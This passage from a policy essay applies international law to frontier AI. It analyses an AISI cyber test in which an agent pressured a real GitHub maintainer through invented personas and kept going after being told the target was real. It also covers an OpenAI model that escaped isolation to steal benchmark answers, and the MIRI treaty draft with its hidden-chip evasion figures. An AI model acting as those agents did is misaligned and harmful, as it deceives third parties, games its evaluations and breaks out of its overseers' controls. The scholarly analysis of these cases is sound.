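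The law firm Lowenstein Sandler has discussed the incident under contract law and American computer-access statutes, but no international lawyer seems to have published an analysis of it. The application of the six questions below is therefore new and is not a settled legal view.

The test begins with the actor, which here could be the agent, the companies that built the models or the British state. International law does not treat a model as a legal person, and it puts no relevant duty on Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI, however, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so its conduct is attributable to the United Kingdom.

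It is less clear whether that includes everything the agent did. The legal researcher Marques notes that, under the articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This rule may not extend to the agent, because the articles assume a human being behind every act, as Verfassungsblog (2024) points out. Just Security likewise says that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. It is simpler to look at the officials' decisions to open the internet connection, disable the filters and rely on general monitoring instead of watching the runs live. Those decisions are human conduct by a state organ, so the attribution problem does not arise, and the legal question is whether they breached a duty.

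The answer to the first question, whether any rule bound the actor, is yes, because general international law binds the United Kingdom. The second, whether a rule forbade the conduct, is much harder. The principle of non-intervention probably does not apply, since the agent put pressure on a software maintainer, not on a government's choices. The Council of Europe convention was not in force, and the United Kingdom had signed but not ratified it.

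The closest rule is sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether it is a separate rule in cyberspace. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) divides them into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another country is unlawful. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of function or interference with a governmental function for a violation. The United Kingdom denies that international law has yet developed such a rule, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

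On the Western majority's view, there was no breach, because the maintainer rejected the code and nothing stopped working. On the strictest view, a lawyer could argue that using false accounts against the rules of GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, was unauthorised access. But a foreign state would have to make that complaint. The most obvious candidate is the United States, where GitHub is based, but it has not said that it accepts the strict rule. Another state may also have had an interest, since Thubron mentions in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the agent signed one message in Danish to convince a Danish-speaking maintainer. Even if the strict rule became custom, a state that had consistently objected to it while it was forming could claim not to be bound.

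The other possibility is the duty of due diligence, which concerns harm to other states, and AISI found no such harm. The answer to the second question is therefore "probably not". If one thinks that international law ought to prevent tests like this, the diagnosis is legal failure.

There would also have been few means of enforcement. The United Kingdom had no international duty to report the incident, and other governments had no right to inspect AISI's systems. Schwab and colleagues found that no instrument in their sample, including the EU's, imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. The public knows about this incident because AISI chose to publish it and to ask METR, an outside organisation, to review it. GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service and helped remove what they had left behind, but this was a private remedy under a contract.

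Changing one fact at a time shows how much depends on the outcome and the operator.

| Event | Whose conduct? | Was an international rule broken? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, as it happened | The UK's, at least for setting it up | Probably not | Legal failure, though without harm |
| The same test, but the project accepts the code and a hospital network abroad fails | The UK's, at least for setting it up | Yes, on the Western majority's view, if lawyers attribute the agent's act to the UK; the UK rejects the rule | Unsettled law; if there was a breach, probably missing enforcement powers |
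| A private company runs the test, with the same damage | The company's | Only if the state where it operates failed to take due care | Legal failure unless the state was careless |

A version of the third event nearly happened the same month. During one of OpenAI's own tests, its models escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Thubron reports that the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that policymakers and the public depend on voluntary disclosure to learn about it. Martin, who writes on cyber security, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier wondering what international crisis would have followed if the model had been Chinese. The legal position would have been much the same, but governments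 would probably have tried much harder to find a way to blame the Chinese state.

### When is an agent's harm foreseeable?

Suppose a Brazilian logistics firm rents an agent based on an American model and runs it on servers in Ireland. The firm tells the agent to speed up a delivery, and the agent locks a port in Kenya out of its scheduling system so that the firm's ship can unload first. Medicines spoil on the other ships. No state did this, so Kenya would have to show that Brazil, Ireland or the United States failed to take reasonable care. Each could reply that it knew nothing about the agent and that the cause lay in another country. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction.

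Lawyers usually divide causation into two steps. The first, which Marques calls factual causation, asks whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. In the port case, the harm required the firm's order, the American model and the Irish servers, so this step excludes almost nobody. The second, legal causation, asks whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible. Verfassungsblog adds that the International Law Commission did not make factual causation a basis for attributing conduct to a state. Causation matters instead when the rule itself forbids causing harm and when the victim claims compensation.

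Just Security argues that there is a gap here, because state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm and an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Marques thinks the gap is smaller, because states that release AI tools into connected networks know that some unintended effects are possible. The Stuxnet malware, for example, was reportedly aimed at particular industrial equipment but spread far beyond it. If a state uses such a tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, Marques would treat the predictable kinds of harm as foreseeable. Only unusually sophisticated interference by an outsider might break the chain of causation.

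The disagreement depends partly on how precisely one has to foresee the harm. Nobody at AISI could have predicted that an agent would invent several people to argue with one maintainer. It was much easier to predict that a persistent agent with an open internet connection and no filters might attack something outside the exercise. AISI says the severity surprised it, but admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake.

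What counts as foreseeable has changed since July. AISI (2026) published a further investigation in October, and Anthropic published its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often continued after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Other models carried out similar attacks in simulations.

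*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the next organisation in this position may find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the result. The same reasoning should apply to governments. If a state body repeated the July exercise in 2027 with the same settings and someone was hurt, the argument that it had failed to take due care would be much stronger, even though the text of the law would not have changed. One drawback is that a government that never tests models can more easily plead ignorance, unless courts ask what it should have known, as the ICJ did with Albania.

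### Is existing law enough?

Some lawyers argue that existing law is adequate and already applies to AI. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law is technology-neutral. The ICJ, for instance, has held that the laws on the use of force and the conduct of war cover all weapons, including those invented later. States can interpret general rules to fit new technology. A new treaty would take years, technology might overtake it, and governments might accept weaker standards than they have now to reach consensus. The article concedes that international law's enforcement mechanisms are "notoriously scarce". CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agent shows why we need federal rules* makes a similar argument about the United States. It says frameworks for governing autonomous AI exist there and only the desire to apply them is missing.

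Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that international law wrongly puts the burden on states, although a few companies make the important decisions. Some of these companies have more resources than the countries in which they operate, and contract law, trade secrets and limits on liability protect them at home. Figueroa also argues that the Council of Europe convention repeats accepted principles without adding new ways to manage the risks. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues that national rules and voluntary commitments leave gaps, because developers can move to the country with the weakest rules, and that only a treaty organisation could close those gaps.

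The two sides are partly discussing different conduct. The rule of non-intervention already forbids a government to use AI to sabotage a foreign election, so a treaty that repeated the prohibition would add little without better detection or penalties. If a company releases a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, no international rule binds the company. The biological weapons treaty might oblige the company's home state to act if Berman's argument about synthetic DNA also applies to software, but no government seems bound to accept that it does. The critics have the better case about such models, and the mapping supports them, because so few national rules deal with that danger.

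Model theft is harder to classify. Kurosaki considers a foreign intelligence service that copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The victim's copy keeps working, so in the view of most Western states the theft does not violate sovereignty. The United States has restricted the export of weights on national security grounds, but it has avoided endorsing the rule that would make stealing them unlawful, because that rule would also restrict its own spying. It therefore has no clear right to take countermeasures against the thief. Stricter enforcement would not help, because governments disagree about what the law is. They could settle this without a treaty by publicly stating that they consider such intrusions unlawful and accepting the same limit on themselves.

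For risks from private companies, the quickest fixes may be domestic. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. They also report the opposing view of the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks that countries without a frontier developer have little power over the companies that build the models, and that even the EU will find it politically hard to enforce its Act against them. European rules also may not change practice elsewhere, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. But much of the EU's code concerns the model itself, and maintaining a safer version for one market would be expensive.

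eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out a law requiring companies to have their models tested before release. Such a law would give the government a binding rule to enforce against developers, but it would not have covered AISI's exercise in July unless it also applied to testers.

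## Where would an international limit on frontier AI fail first?

A British testing law would not apply to a developer that trains its models abroad and sells nothing in Britain. An international limit would have to bind governments, above all those of the United States and China, and give each reason to believe that the others were obeying it. No such treaty exists, but several researchers have drafted one, so we can apply the six questions to a text before any government has violated it.

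### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want states to halt progress towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think that building it too early would plausibly cause human extinction and that the halt might last for decades.

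The draft's central rule is a compute threshold. Training a model means adjusting its weights through a vast amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. A separate limit of 10²³ covers further training of finished models, because governments cannot recall powerful models that companies have already published. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by the middle of 2025.

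The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies.

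The draft treaty's limit on training would be verified by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors would work at these sites continuously, with cameras and power meters, and could rerun declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. The treaty's technical body would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious place, which the host would have to open within 24 hours.

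A member that suspects a breach can demand an explanation within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can require tighter monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. The weapons treaties leave the use of force to the Security Council, but this draft authorises any member, as a last resort, to take "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members promise not to treat such a strike as aggression.

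Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and say that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. A training run is hard to describe as an armed attack, though, or even an imminent one. Members could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory. But a treaty cannot remove the Charter's protection from a state that has not joined the treaty, so bombing that state's data centre might well breach the Charter's ban on force.

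The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier design on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much the same limits. Its council, however, would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would approve inspections by majority vote.

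### Certifying governments instead

A milder proposal would inspect governments rather than chips. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify a state if its regulators enforced agreed standards for civilian AI. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states chips. The UN's civil aviation agency already audits how well each state oversees air safety.

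This design relies on outcasting, so no state has to threaten an air strike, and a company's home state has a commercial reason to regulate it. But it excludes military AI, and auditors who check a regulator's procedures would probably not find a laboratory that the government was hiding. It also leaves the standards to later negotiation. If the standards were low, a state could keep its certificate while its companies built the models that worry MIRI.

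Which design looks better depends on the danger being addressed. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas on criteria such as whether harm crosses borders and whether companies could move to escape a rule. It finds strong benefits from international cooperation on overseeing computing providers, evaluating models and monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits from cooperation on controlling where chips go. The MIRI draft depends on such controls because a single undeclared data centre could defeat its purpose.

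Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to the treaty they propose. The United States and China would begin by declaring that neither will be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then give each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify them. Presumably, Downs would call the early stages shallow, while Chayes and Chayes would see them as the way reluctant states get started.

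### Regulating a stand-in for danger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. So they propose limiting computation, a proxy that is easier to measure.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, defines *governance misspecification* as a legal rule's reliance on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. Suppose a park bans vehicles to protect visitors from diesel fumes. The ban is overinclusive because it keeps out electric cars. If the purpose was to stop loud music, the ban is underinclusive because visitors can carry in speakers. A rough proxy can still make a good rule. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

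An underinclusive rule is a form of legal failure. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never "in orbit". The missile could have evaded American early-warning radar without breaking the treaty. The United States improved its radar, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that explicitly covered such missiles.

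Proxies for computing power have gone out of date especially fast. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and then four more times, reaching 85,000 million in 2000. By then, buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked, but the controls stayed in force until 2006.

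A limit on training computation would probably become too lax over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would take about a ninth as much two years later. After a little over four years, it would take 10²² FLOP, an amount anyone may use without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Developers can also improve results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, and that computation doesn't count towards a training limit.

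This is why the draft restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. It also lets the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately, although either member of the Council can veto the change after thirty days. The technical body would test models trained below the limit to see whether they were becoming dangerous. These provisions follow most of the misspecification article's recommendations, namely frequent review, quick updates and a clear statement of the rule's purpose.

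Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as the best measure available for a first filter, because it correlates with ability and risk, regulators can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they accept that it is an imperfect proxy. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, to be updated over time. The EU's AI Act uses its threshold this way. The MIRI draft relies more heavily on its threshold, because nobody examines models below 10²².

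Experts also disagree widely about where to set the limit. Of eight proposals for international agreements, only four would ban training runs above a specific amount of computation. MIRI's threshold is the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations, and two of the others use 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Another weakness of the same eight proposals is that most of their measures concern monitored sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Members therefore have to stop monitored sites from doing forbidden work, bring every new chip into a monitored site, and find the chips that owners have hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten ask which of these tasks becomes impossible first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

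Controlling monitored sites should remain feasible, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power to a whole building if they have doubts. Tracking new chips should also be feasible for some years, because production is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

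Inspectors searching for hidden chips do not know where to look. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chilling plants that would look odd on a building of its size. Satellites can usually detect such sites. In tests, one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

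The table compares these limits with the MIRI threshold. The times are for chips running at half their top speed, which Scher and colleagues also assume in their calculation for 16 chips.

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Unusually heavy cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
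| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

A cluster could therefore break the MIRI limit within two weeks while being only a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. Electricity records would help little. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

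Paper trails help more, but they leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. The facilities that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the total, so about 17 million chips have no publicly confirmed location. Most of these are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if its owner deliberately concealed it.

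The detection limit of 10 megawatts comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. If a treaty tracks every new chip, members have to search for existing chips only once, at the start, and most chips remain useful for only a few years. Each year the treaty is delayed adds to the stock of chips that the search would have to cover.

### Three invented breaches

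Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and, despite the research restrictions, training methods have kept improving threefold each year. Two years in, a company reports a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit of 10²⁴. The inspectors find only approved methods and sign off on the run. The model is about as capable as one that would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began, eight times the limit. The treaty binds the company's home state but permits the run, so this is a legal failure. The inspectors could have refused to sign off, which they could not have done under a treaty with only a threshold.

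Cutting the limit ninefold would restore its original meaning but make it harder to enforce, because 1,000 hidden chips could break the new limit in little more than a day, compared with twelve days for the old one.

Suppose a ministry in another member state keeps 1,000 chips in a former cold store, bought through a shell company before the treaty. In four months the chips perform 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ban. The rule binds the state and forbids both the run and the undeclared chips. The third question, whether anyone had the power to detect the conduct, is harder to answer. Members have a legal right to request an inspection, but the chillers on the roof look normal for a cold store, and nobody has a reason to pick this building. This case is closest to missing enforcement powers, although what is missing is detection technology, which another clause would not supply. As with the Soviet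 biological laboratories, the best hope is probably a defector, and the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and forbids anyone to punish them.

In the last case, suppose the cold store belongs to one of the two Council members, and an engineer escapes with records that convince everyone of the violation. The Council acts only by consensus, and the draft's article on disputes does not make an accused member step aside, so the accused member can block the finding and the Council finds no violation. Any other member may still impose sanctions or take Protective Actions on its own. None does, because the offender has nuclear weapons and is the largest customer for their exports. The first "no" comes at the fifth question, so this is an enforcement failure like the one on the Velm.

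If the offender had been a small country, the United States and China would probably have agreed on a response within days. The treaty would then be enforced against weak states but optional for the two that matter most. The fifteen-member council in the other draft could at least outvote an accused country on whether to inspect. But the United States and China might not join a body that could outvote them, and a majority vote would not make any country more willing to attack a nuclear power.

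Of the three, the hidden cluster seems the most likely to come first, because the draft's limit is low enough for undetectable sites to break. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than thirty years to reach it, so the weakness would instead be in what the rule allowed.

### Would states sign, and would they cheat?

States can commit these breaches only after joining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that anything less than a global treaty on the specialised hardware would be inadequate, because closing one company's or one country's data centres would leave the others running. Some critics share his fear of superintelligence but think a treaty would fail too.

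They first cite broken commitments on nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the NPT and later built a bomb. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. They also think governments will see AI differently from nuclear war. American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, but a government may believe that the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently. A government that expects to win outright has no reason to fear the later punishment that Downs and colleagues' model depends on.

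The critics also argue that a flawed treaty could be worse than none. Cautious developers would stop while secretive governments carried on, as the Soviet Union did after signing the ban on biological weapons. AI chips are harder to control than uranium, because researchers may find ways to train models on ordinary processors spread over many sites.

Supporters answer that a treaty can gain time even if states break it. North Korea tested its first bomb 21 years after it joined the NPT, although nobody can say how much of that delay the treaty caused. The time gained by pausing AI development would depend on which countries took part. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that a pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

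*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the same website as the fifteen-member draft, argues that the payoffs would give a government that understood the danger no reason to race, since it would die too. It adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. Supporters also reply that ordinary processors train large models so slowly that a useful cluster would be huge and therefore visible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such processors out of their analysis, so that question remains open.

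The answer depends mainly on what governments believe about superintelligence. If leaders think it would kill them, the treaty is shallow in Downs's sense, because it requires them to give up something they no longer want. If they think it would make them supreme, few treaties have been deeper. Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. Critics add that evidence strong enough to persuade them might arrive too late. Some also think the main obstacle is domestic, because a small group of American companies and officials are ahead and want to stay there.

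Verification matters even if leaders are only partly convinced. Without inspectors, nobody could disprove Soviet suspicions about American biological weapons. An inspection system could most help governments that fear AI but distrust one another.

### Local officials in China

A government can also sign in good faith and then fail to control its own officials. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Miotti and colleagues and another of the eight proposals, would rely on national regulators that are adequately independent of politics. Such independence is hard to secure anywhere, as the American offshore drilling regulator showed before the Macondo disaster, and harder still in a one-party state.

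In China, local governments carry out much of the enforcement of national rules. Beijing rewards local leaders for growth and investment, which gives them a reason to protect successful local companies from those rules. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in the northern provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. Their behaviour changed after the central government bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams.

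A similar thing could happen to a limit on AI. Suppose a Chinese provincial government has built a data centre and a laboratory that it regards as a regional champion. When national inspectors announce a visit, local officials delay them while the laboratory hides its records. China would still be in breach, since the law of state responsibility treats the conduct of local authorities as the state's own. But the failure is closer to the last of the six questions, because Beijing wanted to comply and did not have full control. Sanctions against China would punish the wrong people, although a government could also pretend to lack control, as Downs warned about incapacity in general.

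The treaty could require central inspectors to visit sites and let international inspectors accompany them. China already accepts this in its civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside national agencies that are technically competent, though not independent of the Communist Party. Negotiators could also offer local authorities equipment and training as technical support, which would put observers on site without accusing anyone.

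### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal would build compliance into AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, describes agents that obey their government unless an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Suppose two states promise not to attack each other's electricity grids. If an officer tells an AI agent doing intelligence work to plant malicious code in the other state's grid, the agent refuses and carries on with its other work.

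The idea is meant to make treaties on advanced AI easier to accept. Governments resist inspections that would expose their secrets, but they might be willing to show one another that their agents follow an agreed text. Such agents should also be less useful for finding and exploiting loopholes. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. Like the equipment rule for oil tankers, the approach relies on design rather than on good behaviour.

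The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, and leaves private ones for later. It would not stop people from training a forbidden model themselves. A government could also keep an unrestricted agent for the jobs its treaty-following agents refuse, so other states would need to know which agent was doing the work and on which chips, which brings back the problem of hidden clusters.

It is also unclear whether developers can make agents follow a treaty reliably, given how Mythos 5 behaved in AISI's replays. Even an obedient agent would have to interpret vague text, as Hale and Orr did with the workshop. It could apply the general rules for interpreting treaties, or states could set up a special tribunal to settle unclear cases, but an agent that always chose its government's preferred reading would not restrain that government.

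*Treaty-Following AI* also recommends interpreting the articles on state responsibility so that a state is responsible for what its AI agents do, a question lawyers have not settled. The scheme could work technically without this interpretation, but if an agent broke the treaty, its government could argue that the breach was not its own.
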